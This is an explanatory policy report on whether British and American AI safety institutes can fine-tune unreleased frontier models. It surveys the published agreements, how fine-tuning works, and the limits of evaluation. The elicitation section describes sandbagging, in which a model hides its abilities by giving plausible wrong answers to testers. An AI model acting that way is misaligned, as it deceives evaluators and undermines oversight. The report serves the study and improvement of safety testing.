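# Fine-tuning access for AI safety institutes testing pre-release frontier models

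## What the institutes test and what fine-tuning access means

The United Kingdom and the United States each run a government body that tests the most capable AI models, some of them before their release to customers. The testers usually give a model tasks and record its answers. Fine-tuning access would also let them train an unreleased model on examples or rewards of their choosing, then test the resulting version. Both bodies work by voluntary agreement, so developers decide whether to grant this access, and much of what developers have granted or refused is not public.

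### The two institutes

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. It reasoned that most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and that nobody outside could verify the results. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government's founding paper, listed four things to test: capabilities that help people do harm (cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, disinformation), effects on society such as manipulation and bias, the strength of safeguards, and abilities that might lead to loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or replicating autonomously. By early February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before deployment, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

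The founding paper also mentions fine-tuning. In it, the UK government listed secure methods for fine-tuning systems with sensitive data among the tools the institute might build. This does not amount to a claim that the institute may train a company's unreleased model.

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which let it keep the abbreviation AISI. In the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers tied the new name to security-related risks: weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, which seems somewhat inconsistent with the same announcement's promise that it would no longer focus on bias, one of its original evaluation priorities. Model testing in the security fields, though,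 seems to have continued as before. The institute remains a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It advertises over 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models" to potential job applicants, but doesn't specify what kind of access.

The American body has had three names in three years. On 1 November 2023, according to a client note by the law firm Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the Department of Commerce announced that it would establish a US AI Safety Institute through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. On 3 June 2025, the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard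 Lutnick*, 2025). By October 2026 it had taken its present name, which is also the title of its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The latest change fits an executive order by President Trump to rename AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply with the order. NIST's current list of the center's duties repeats the Department of Commerce's June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Under both lists, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

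The American center is much smaller than its British counterpart and has lately published less. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November 2026 carried by ABC News, put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An earlier CNA report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, described a plan to move three senior officials there outright. The center's silence in late 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what access it has.

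### Advice without a licence

Neither institute licenses models, so a developer can release a model regardless of the findings. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute "is not a regulator", that it would not be responsible for release decisions, and that its evaluations would not aim to certify any system as safe.

The position in the US is similar on paper. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to join a voluntary review that gives the government 30 days with a new model before it goes to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order stops short of formal licensing, and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Section 3(c), quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human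 Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), states that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

Some observers think this description is no longer accurate. In June 2026 the administration applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, which forced their removal from public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that this turned the voluntary framework into "de facto licensing". Conner (2026) uses the same term in *The Many Open Questions* and adds that the administration has not released the framework's text, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That last uncertainty matters for the British institute, which depends on American companies for many of the models it tests.

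The critics have a point about pressure, since a developer that has seen a competitor temporarily lose its product will hesitate to decline a "voluntary" review. But export control is a separate legal power, and none of the center's listed duties lets it block a release or demand a particular kind of access. An institute that wants to fine-tune an unreleased model still has to ask the developer, and gets only the access the developer agrees to.

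### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to calculate how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. Fine-tuning makes further small changes to the weights of a model that already works. The two main ways to do this require different things from the tester.

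In supervised fine-tuning the tester supplies worked examples. The process runs like this:

1. The tester writes or collects pairs: a prompt x and the answer y that a capable model ought to give.
2. The training program feeds in each prompt and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the wanted answer. From these it computes a loss, which is large when the model finds the wanted answer unlikely: L(θ) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where θ stands for all the weights and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer.
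3. It works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way: θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ), with η as the size of the step.
4. After many such steps it saves the result as a new version of the model. The original version still exists, unchanged, beside it.

In reinforcement learning, the tester supplies tasks and a way to score attempts, but no example answers. The model attempts each task many times, and a scoring program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the code ran and 0 if it did not. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest version of this update is much like the supervised one, except that the examples are the model's own attempts and each counts in proportion to its score.

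To use supervised fine-tuning, an institute needs demonstrations, so a person or another model must already be able to do the task. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but the model must sometimes succeed, because a run in which every attempt scores zero gives the training program nothing to reinforce. It also needs a live connection between the model, the test environment and the training program, often over a great many attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning might only require the developer to accept a file of demonstrations.

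Testers can fine-tune a model without receiving its weights by using a fine-tuning API, an interface for submitting training jobs. The tester uploads data, the developer's computers do the training, and the tester can then use the retrained model. Customers already do this with some commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The developer can screen the data, refuse a job, limit the training methods on offer and see everything the tester submits. A tester who has the weights faces none of these limits and can retrain the model as often as the hardware allows, but a copy of the model is then outside the developer's premises, which creates a risk of theft.

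Institutes don't need the developer's permission to fine-tune models whose weights have been published. The UK AI Security Institute studied open-weight protein models this way in October 2026. According to its summary, filtering the original training data worked as a safeguard but did not necessarily last against fine-tuning. Access is a problem for closed models, especially before release.

### Four kinds of access that are easy to confuse

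Developers and testers use several easily confused phrases for deeper access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful taxonomy of what outside evaluators might receive. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, but sees none of the internals. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals or the ability to train on custom data. White-box access opens the internals fully and lets the evaluator set the training rule as well as the data.

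| What the tester gets | What is different from the public product | Who chooses the training | Level in Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helpful-only model | The developer has left out the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests | The developer | Black-box |
| Filters switched off | The model is the same; separate programs that screen prompts and answers no longer run | Nobody; no training takes place | Black-box |
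| Fine-tuning on custom data | The weights change in response to the tester's examples | The tester chooses the data | Grey-box |
| White-box access | The tester can read and alter internal states and can write a custom loss function | The tester chooses data and method | White-box |

The helpful-only model is in the lowest class because the tester still only types prompts and reads answers. Its weights differ from those of the public version, but the developer made that change.

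Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a certain kind of server. In the public product, a filter blocks the request. With the filter off, the model refuses. The helpful-only version tries but gets stuck halfway. The tester can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or just handles this sort of task clumsily, so she trains it on a few hundred worked examples of break-ins to other servers and tries again. With white-box access, she could also examine the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer) when it gets stuck, or devise a training method that no API offers.

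Charnock and colleagues are inconsistent about where fine-tuning belongs in their scheme. One passage includes the ability to fine-tune in white-box access, but their table and fuller description put fine-tuning on custom data one level down, in grey-box access, and reserve only the custom loss function for white-box access. The table is more exact and fits real arrangements better, since a developer may accept a tester's data without exposing anything else. It lists the grey-box item as "unfiltered" fine-tuning, which suggests that a commercial service that rejects harmful training examples would not count. The table also has no entry for reinforcement learning. A tester who supplies her own scoring program provides more than data but less than a new loss function, so this probably belongs between the two levels.

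The labels also combine kinds of access that a tester would want to distinguish. Grey-box access covers both fine-tuning and log-probabilities (the model's own figures for how likely each token was), so an institute could truthfully report it without having trained anything. A report's mention of a helpful-only model or disabled filters is not evidence for or against fine-tuning.

### Elicitation and the meaning of a failed test

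A test records what a model did on one occasion, under one set of conditions. A model that passes has the ability being tested, but a model that fails may have it too, because the tester may not have tried hard enough to bring it out. This effort is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, more attempts, tools, more computing time, further training, or a better scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and act in many steps). Elicitation can change the result a great deal even when the model stays the same. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising the usual caps on how much computation an agent may use changed its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, and even how fast the frontier appeared to move. The UK government had worried from the beginning that evaluators would underestimate systems, and put the problem on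 the institute's first research agenda. Charnock and colleagues call an evaluation's failure to detect a dangerous capability a false negative.

A model may score low on a test because the tester made too little effort to draw out its ability. It may also be sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability in a way that hides that ability. A tester can see a refusal, but a sandbagging model gives a plausible wrong answer that looks just like incompetence. Better prompts may not help much if the model is holding back.

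Training is attractive in both cases because it acts on the weights directly, whatever the reason for the poor performance. If a model still fails after competent fine-tuning on closely related tasks, that failure is much stronger evidence of its limits than the first one was. But training can also add an ability that the model didn't have before. A few dozen examples showing what form an answer should take probably reveal something the model could already do, whereas extensive training in virology may have taught it the subject. No sharp line separates revealing an ability from teaching one, and where to draw it depends on the threat. A tester worried that someone will steal the weights and retrain them would count both results as dangerous, while one who wants to know what the released product can do for an ordinary user would not.

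## What the published agreements say about fine-tuning

No published agreement gives an AI institute the right to fine-tune an unreleased model, and none forbids it. Governments and companies have described several unpublished agreements in press releases and summaries, but those descriptions don't mention fine-tuning. Such a right may still exist, because some of the agreements most likely to contain one do not appear to be public.

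| Agreement | Parties | Is the text public? | Does it bind? | Wording on access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies | Yes | No | None |
| UK-US institute partnership, April 2024 | The two governments | Summary only | Not stated in the summary | None in the summary |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Yes | No | No promise of access |
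| US memoranda, August 2024, later renegotiated | US institute with Anthropic and with OpenAI | Apparently not | No, according to press coverage | "Access to major new models" |
| UK-Anthropic memorandum, February 2025 | UK government and Anthropic | Yes | No | None |
| UK-OpenAI memorandum, July 2025 | UK government and OpenAI | Yes | No | None |
| UK-Google DeepMind memorandum, December 2025 | UK government and Google | Yes | No | "Priority technical access" |
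| Research memorandum, December 2025 | UK institute and Google DeepMind | Apparently not | Not stated | Access to "proprietary models, data and ideas" |
| US agreements, May 2026 | US institute with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Apparently not | Not stated | Evaluation before public release |
| UK-Microsoft partnership, May 2026 | UK institute and Microsoft | Apparently not | Not stated | None in the announcements |

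### The summits and the UK-US partnership

The document that British officials later called a "testing agreement at Bletchley" is a chair's record of a meeting. On 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. The companies present included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) says the companies signed on to a "non-binding agreement". The statement is non-binding, but "signed" seems a little too strong, since the British chair issued it on everyone's behalf.

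The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) gives the full text. The participants acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. They made developers responsible for devising and conducting safety tests, and gave governments an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for models developed within their own countries. The restriction to domestic models was awkward for Britain, which wanted to test American companies' models, although the statement also preserves governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory. The statement does not contain the word "access". An institute could cite Bletchley as political support for testing a model early, but the statement does not specify what the institute may do to the model once it has it.

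In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, the institute's chair wrote that "real engagement" from the leading companies on pre-deployment testing had followed the Bletchley agreement, but he did not give the terms of that engagement.

Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum on 1 April 2024 to link their two institutes, according to the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The UK government published a note of the memorandum's "key elements", *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). In it, the two sides say they intend to develop a shared approach to evaluations, carry out at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model", explore staff exchanges and share information. Because the joint test would use a publicly accessible model, it doesn't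 raise the question of pre-release access.

UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes the deal more broadly, including an agreement to "share model access", a phrase missing from the government's summary. The U.S. Commerce Department's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* emphasizes information-sharing, cooperation and personnel exchanges. The UK-US document never mentions training, but if the institutes could share their access with each other, a company that let one of them train its model might in effect have let both.

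But no developer was a party to it, and two governments can't extend a permission that a company gave to only one of them. That seems to be why the summary makes information-sharing subject to national laws "and contracts". In the one early exchange with public details, the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and passed its findings to the American institute, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, a later technology pact with Britain, commits the two institutes to work on measurement practice, model capabilities and exchanges of talent, but its passage on the institutes does not mention access to models.

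At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are public and voluntary. They promised to assess the risks of their most capable models before deployment and to consider outside evaluations where appropriate, including those by their home governments. A developer could keep that promise by reading the results of an ordinary question-and-answer test. The commitments let each company decide how much access to give outsiders.

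### "Access to major new models"

The US AI Safety Institute's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to granting access directly. The institute announced them on 29 August 2024 in a NIST release, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. According to NIST, each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive "access to major new models" both "prior to and following their public release". The release describes the memoranda but does not reproduce them, and their text does not appear to have been published since. FedScoop's report and Jackson's (2024) *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* rely on the release and on statements from company executives.

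Jackson calls the memoranda "non-legally binding agreements"; NIST's release does not address whether they are binding. Jackson also notes that breaking a voluntary memorandum would bring no penalties, whereas a California AI bill then awaiting the governor's signature would have penalized violations. Even if the memoranda did mention fine-tuning, the institute could probably do little more than remind the company of what it had agreed to. FedScoop still judged that the memoranda went deeper than the safety commitments the Biden administration had earlier obtained from 16 companies (separate from the Seoul commitments), because the memoranda let the government review the models.

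"Access" could reasonably be read to include training. NIST put no limit on the kind of access. It also wrote that the agreements would enable collaborative research on evaluating risks and on "methods to mitigate those risks", and mentioned "exploratory research on advanced AI systems". Many mitigations are training methods, such as teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, and researchers may need to train the model further to test how well that refusal training holds up. On this reading, fine-tuning falls within the purpose of the agreements, even though NIST never names it.

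The narrower reading seems to fit the release as a whole better. Access to a model normally means being able to use it. A company that lets a customer send prompts hasn't agreed to retrain the model on the customer's data, and companies that offer fine-tuning offer it as a separate service. NIST also said the institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI "feedback" on potential safety improvements to "their models", which suggests that the government would test and advise while the companies did any retraining. Joint research on mitigations would then not require the institute to change any weights itself. It could test a model, report a weakness and test the company's revised version.

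The word "framework" complicates both readings, because a framework for receiving access may leave the details of each test to a later arrangement, perhaps one for each model. In that case the memoranda might not settle even basic matters, such as how many prompts testers may send or for how long. NIST's release leaves these out too, along with filters, helpful-only versions and the meaning of "major". Since the release omits so much about the depth of access, its omission of fine-tuning isn't a sign that the parties considered training and rejected it.

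The published wording probably allows fine-tuning if a company agrees to it, but gives the institute no good grounds to insist. As far as outsiders can tell, an official who asked to train an unreleased Claude or GPT model in September 2024 would have been asking for more than the agreements provided for.

### The American agreements after 2025

NIST stated in May 2026 that the parties to the 2024 memoranda had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives to the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". Neither statement dates the new terms, but the secretary issued his directives in June 2025, so the renegotiation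 must have ended between then and May 2026.

Nobody outside can compare the old terms with the new ones. The change of purpose is easier to follow, because the directives focus on national security. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* says the center's task is to work with American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, including malicious cyber actors. The new purpose may have led the parties to agree on deeper access in a few dangerous fields, or it may have changed only the preamble. The agreements seem to have remained voluntary. OpenAI used the word "voluntary" in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025), and the House Science Committee (2026), in the charter for a January hearing, listed "establishing voluntary agreements" with AI companies among the center's tasks.

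On 5 May 2026 the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* provides more detail than the 2024 release. The agreements allow evaluation before a model is publicly available, assessment after deployment and "targeted research". By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST did not say whether any of these evaluations involved training.

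In the most informative sentence of its release, NIST wrote that, to allow thorough evaluation of national security risks, "developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards". NIST presented this as something developers often do, not as a term of the agreements, and "frequently" implies that they sometimes don't. Disabling a filter or providing a helpful-only version would be enough to make the statement true, even if CAISI never submitted a training example.

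Still, the sentence is mild evidence that the center did not have fine-tuning access. NIST was evidently willing to advertise unusual access, and it chose this example. If developers had also let the center retrain their models, a release meant to show how thoroughly the government tests would have been a natural place to mention it. I don't put much weight on this, since officials may have thought training too sensitive or too technical for a press release.

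The agreements also "support testing in classified environments" and leave room to respond quickly to advances in AI. Fine-tuning on secret material would make the most sense in classified facilities, where a tester could train a model on weapons data that no company employee has clearance to read. That would require either a copy of the weights inside the facility or some secure way of training them from there, and NIST mentions neither. The flexible drafting may let the parties add new kinds of testing without signing or announcing a new agreement, so fine-tuning could begin under the existing agreements without any public record.

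NIST uses the terms "receive access" and "provide", which could mean either a transfer of the model weights or a remote connection to the developer's computers. News reports can make the arrangement sound more settled. Jackson's 2024 headline described the companies as "handing over" frontier models, and Reuters wrote in 2026 that Google, Microsoft and xAI would "hand over" theirs. A reader might conclude that the government receives the weights and could therefore train the models as it pleased.

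Microsoft published its own account, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, on the day of the announcement. The company said it would work with the American center on adversarial assessments, which test for unexpected behaviour, routes to misuse and ways a system can fail. The two would also develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows. The datasets are for "assessing safety, security, and robustness risks", so they seem to be test questions rather than training material. Microsoft did not describe how the center's staff would get access to its unreleased models.

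### Britain's agreements with developers

The UK government has published more complete texts than the US government, but they contain little about testing. Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February. The UK government published it the next day, when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The memorandum mostly concerns public services, scientific progress and support for start-ups. One paragraph provides for Anthropic and the institute to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. It contains no terms on access to models, before or after release.

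The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, published in July 2025, is similar. OpenAI and the government agreed that their cooperation "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with the institute through a new programme for sharing technical information, and that they might explore joint safety research. Information about a model is useful to testers, but it doesn't let them run or train the model.

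Neither memorandum can be the source of the institute's access. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet about eight months before it signed anything that the government has published, and the OpenAI memorandum refers to a partnership that already existed. Some other arrangement, written or informal, must have governed those tests, so we can infer very little from the fact that neither memorandum mentions fine-tuning. Neither mentions pre-release testing either, and that certainly took place.

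Google DeepMind goes further in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025), promising the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" as part of joint research on safety, security and societal resilience. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the memorandum, which runs for 36 months.

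The memorandum's passage on the institute doesn't define "technical access" or specify that the models will be unreleased. The term could cover fine-tuning or a standard programming interface with a higher usage limit. The same memorandum also gives British scientists "priority access" to the company's scientific models and tools, such as AlphaGenome and WeatherNext, where the phrase presumably means early or preferential use. Only the word "technical" might therefore suggest that the institute will get something deeper than a chat window.

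Google DeepMind announced what looks like a separate memorandum with the institute on the same day. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that it broadens the partnership from testing to foundational research and includes "sharing access to our proprietary models, data and ideas". This may be the published wording that leaves the most room for fine-tuning, since researchers often train models in order to study them. One of the three planned subjects is how to monitor a model's written reasoning, and experiments on that could well involve training. Training seems less necessary for the other two, which are AI's effects on people's wellbeing and on the economy. Isaac and Larter do not say which proprietary models the company will share, or whether any will be unreleased.

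The institute's agreement with Microsoft dates from the same week as the American one. Both parties describe it in nearly identical terms, as research on evaluating high-risk capabilities, on the effectiveness of safeguards, and on how conversational systems interact with people in sensitive contexts. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* is only a few sentences long and refers readers to Microsoft for more, but neither party gives access terms.

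Each of the three memoranda with full texts has a clause stating that it is voluntary, not legally binding, and "without prejudice" to binding agreements, meaning that it leaves any such agreement between the parties unchanged. In Google DeepMind's case, the clause also covers future agreements. The clause may be only a lawyer's precaution, but the lack of training terms in the memoranda may not mean that none exist. One would expect a confidentiality agreement or a testing contract to cover security, data handling and permitted uses of a model, and a clause on training would belong with those provisions. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic leaves similar room. The text published by the Australian Government (2026) contains no terms on model access and is "not intended to have legal effect", but it lets the parties set up separate arrangements for particular areas of work. Governments seem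 to use these public memoranda to announce a relationship and to settle the working details elsewhere.

### What officials decline to disclose

The British government has refused to say which models the institute can access. In early January 2026 it was asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute pre-deployment access to their most recent models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models the institute was testing or had access to, citing "commercial and security sensitivities". He added that the institute aims to publish results where possible. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

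The question was about which models the institute had received, not fine-tuning, so Narayan did not refuse to discuss training itself. But a government that won't confirm whether its testers have a model is unlikely to volunteer what they may do with it. His reason would apply at least as well to training terms, because a developer's willingness to let outsiders retrain its model is commercially sensitive, and so is any weakness the retraining exposes.

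On 11 May, six days after the US Commerce Department published its announcement of the 2026 agreements, the link led to an error message and later to the center's home page, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and the reason for the removal remained unclear. The public lost little information, because the wording survives in a bulletin that NIST sent to subscribers. Even so, the American record is thin, since the removed page was a press release and the agreements themselves had never been on the site.

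Narayan was more forthcoming in October 2026, after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. He confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express reported that the institute gets models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers. Narayan did not say what kind of access it gets. He acknowledged that Britain could not count on keeping that access while it depended on technology from elsewhere, but he was very confident that the institute would get to test the newest models.

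## What testers and official codes say a test needs

The UK's AI Security Institute has publicly asked for fine-tuning access. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it published in October 2024 as the AI Safety Institute, draws on its first year of testing to describe what an outside evaluator needs from a developer. The list includes the version of the model that the public will get, a helpful-only version, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and "fine-tuning API access".

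A tester learns something different from each item. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 5 of 100 dangerous virology questions in the form customers will use. With the filters off, it answers 30, so the filters were blocking about 25. The helpful-only version answers 55, which suggests that refusal training was blocking another 25 or so. After fine-tuning on other questions from the same field, the model answers 70. The tester can now estimate what somebody able to retrain the model could get out of it and how much protection each safeguard provides. The institute said it made its request to judge both the level of risk in a system and whether the existing mitigations were sufficient.

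The statement describes a need and names no developer that had met it. The institute also included fine-tuning among the elicitation methods it "uses", along with prompt engineering, adjusting settings such as temperature (which controls how random the model's answers are), breaking safeguards and scaffolding. It had probably trained some models by then, but they may all have been released models. It had tested released models as well as unreleased ones, and anyone can fine-tune a model with published weights or buy a commercial fine-tuning service. If every developer had already been letting the institute train unreleased models, it would have had less reason to list a fine-tuning API as a need.

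A fine-tuning API would also make it harder for testers to keep their methods private. The institute wanted developers to guarantee that they would not log its tests, so that it would not have to reveal its full methods. But a developer can learn a good deal about what a test will measure from the training examples submitted through an API. The institute also acknowledged that fine-tuning might leave evaluators with systems more dangerous than the ones they received, which would then need their own protection.

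Training also takes time. The institute sorted its tests into three tiers. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. Standard tests, which add manual elicitation and some expert probing, take another one to two weeks, and the deepest tests take several weeks. The institute didn't assign fine-tuning to a tier, but "bespoke" elicitation first appears in the standard tier, so training presumably starts there. Testers can prepare training data before the model arrives, but they can't debug a training run on a model they don't have. The institute was considering doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembled the final one. That might leave more time for training, but the institute thought it was still an open scientific question how similar the two models would have to be.

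### The British request of 2023

The UK government had made a similar suggestion a year earlier in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Published on 27 October, a few days before the Bletchley summit, the document lists practices that leading developers could adopt. One is giving external evaluators the ability to "fine-tune" the systems they test, securely and perhaps on computing infrastructure that the developer provides. Others are giving them access to versions without safety mitigations and to families of related models, and allowing enough time for testing, which may need to increase as models become riskier or harder to evaluate.

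These suggestions concerned independent evaluators in general, since the institute did not exist yet. The government also said the document was not policy that companies had to enact, so a developer could decline every suggestion without breaking a promise.

In 2023, the government argued that evaluators who can't fine-tune a model can't fully assess the risks of its "widespread distribution". Once a model's weights have been leaked, stolen or published, anyone with suitable hardware can retrain it, and a test of the original version will miss any capabilities the retraining adds. The 2024 statement is broader and harder to defend, because it applies to any model whose full capabilities an evaluator wants to know, including one that never leaves the developer's computers.

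Neither document requests a copy of the weights. The 2023 menu warns that letting evaluators download a model makes theft or a leak more likely and, unless security is adequate, suggests limiting them to interfaces that prevent copying. A fine-tuning API fits that advice.

### Why a tester needs an advantage over users

The case for training access starts from the fact that failing a test doesn't prove a model lacks the ability. The best score a tester obtains can't be higher than the best score anyone could obtain from the same model, so every test gives a lower limit on what the model can do. But someone deciding on a release needs an upper limit, with some assurance that no outsider will get the model past a dangerous level.

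Users have large advantages over the tester. There may be millions of them, they have months or years rather than days or weeks, and they can use methods invented after the test. The AI Security Institute gave new agent frameworks and newly discovered ways around safeguards as reasons to retest a released model. Let U be the best score that users eventually reach. A tester with only the users' tools and less time should expect S to be lower than U.

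She can make up for this only by having something that users lack. A helpful-only model gives her an advantage because she doesn't have to spend time defeating refusals. Fine-tuning gives her another, since a few hundred training examples may substitute for the better prompts and scaffolds that outsiders would discover over the following year. If the model still fails even with these advantages, it is more reasonable to treat S as a rough upper limit on U.

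The word "rough" matters because the advantage may not be large enough. A poorly done training run can leave a model no better, or even worse, and a new scaffold might later add more than the training did. The institute listed fine-tuning among its methods but said it still had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the "ceiling" open to a well-motivated actor. Charnock and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, claim only that fine-tuning on custom data gives a *more* reliable upper limit.

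One objection to testing a fine-tuned version of a closed model is that customers often can't fine-tune it themselves. If a model fails a hacking test as sold but passes after the institute has trained it, nobody can buy the version that passed, and the developer could fairly complain about a report that called the product dangerous. Some of the institute's own advice supports this complaint. It wrote that a test concerned with inexperienced attackers should imitate their limited experience, perhaps by taking prompts from recordings of such people using AI systems. Charnock and colleagues likewise describe fine-tuning access as especially valuable where users can modify the model. They report that the AI Evaluator Forum, which has drafted a standard for outside evaluations, recommends it for those cases.

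But someone may steal a closed model, or the developer may start selling a fine-tuning service after release, a change that the institute considered significant enough to justify new tests. And a tester who suspects that a model is sandbagging wants to know about the original model, whether or not customers can train it. The objection is a good reason not to present a fine-tuned score as a forecast of what ordinary customers will do, but a much weaker reason not to obtain the score, provided the tester makes clear which threat it applies to.

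A helpful-only model may be enough for many tests of misuse, where the main obstacle is refusal. It avoids refusals without training data, training runs or extra weeks, so an institute with only a few days might sensibly choose it over a fine-tuning API. It is less useful when the model complies but performs poorly, or when it hides what it can do. The tester also has to trust that the developer removed the refusals completely, because any remaining tendency to give vague answers would look like a lack of knowledge. With fine-tuning access, she could check this, or try to train a helpful-only version if the developer had none. The institute asked for both, presumably because it didn't think either could replace the other.

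The opposite worry is that training will make a model look more capable than it is. A model trained on a test's questions, or on close copies of them, may memorise the answers. The institute recognised this risk for elicitation in general, and its remedy is a "dev/test split", which is standard in machine learning. The tester divides the tasks in two, trains the model and tunes prompts using only the development tasks, and then scores the model on test tasks it has never encountered.

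A split works only if the two halves differ. If 200 questions include 20 rewordings of the same problem, a random division will put some on each side, so dividing by topic would be safer. Splitting also leaves fewer tasks in each half, which is a problem when tasks are scarce, as they may be for long cyber-attacks that experts take weeks to build. And a split detects memorisation but doesn't show whether training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one.

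Fine-tuning also makes models harder to compare. The institute gets its baselines by running its tests on publicly available systems, and it has asked how much to tailor elicitation to each model when time is short. If it fine-tuned a new model but had only prompted the previous one, part of any rise in the score would come from the fine-tuning. A careful tester would report the scores from both before and after fine-tuning.

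### What the EU Code requires

The European Union has gone further than Britain in turning such requests into commitments. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has placed legal obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply, drafted by independent experts. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

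The provisions on testing are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which concerns only providers of models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting said they had assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI has signed only this chapter. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the chapter might also shape expectations outside Europe.

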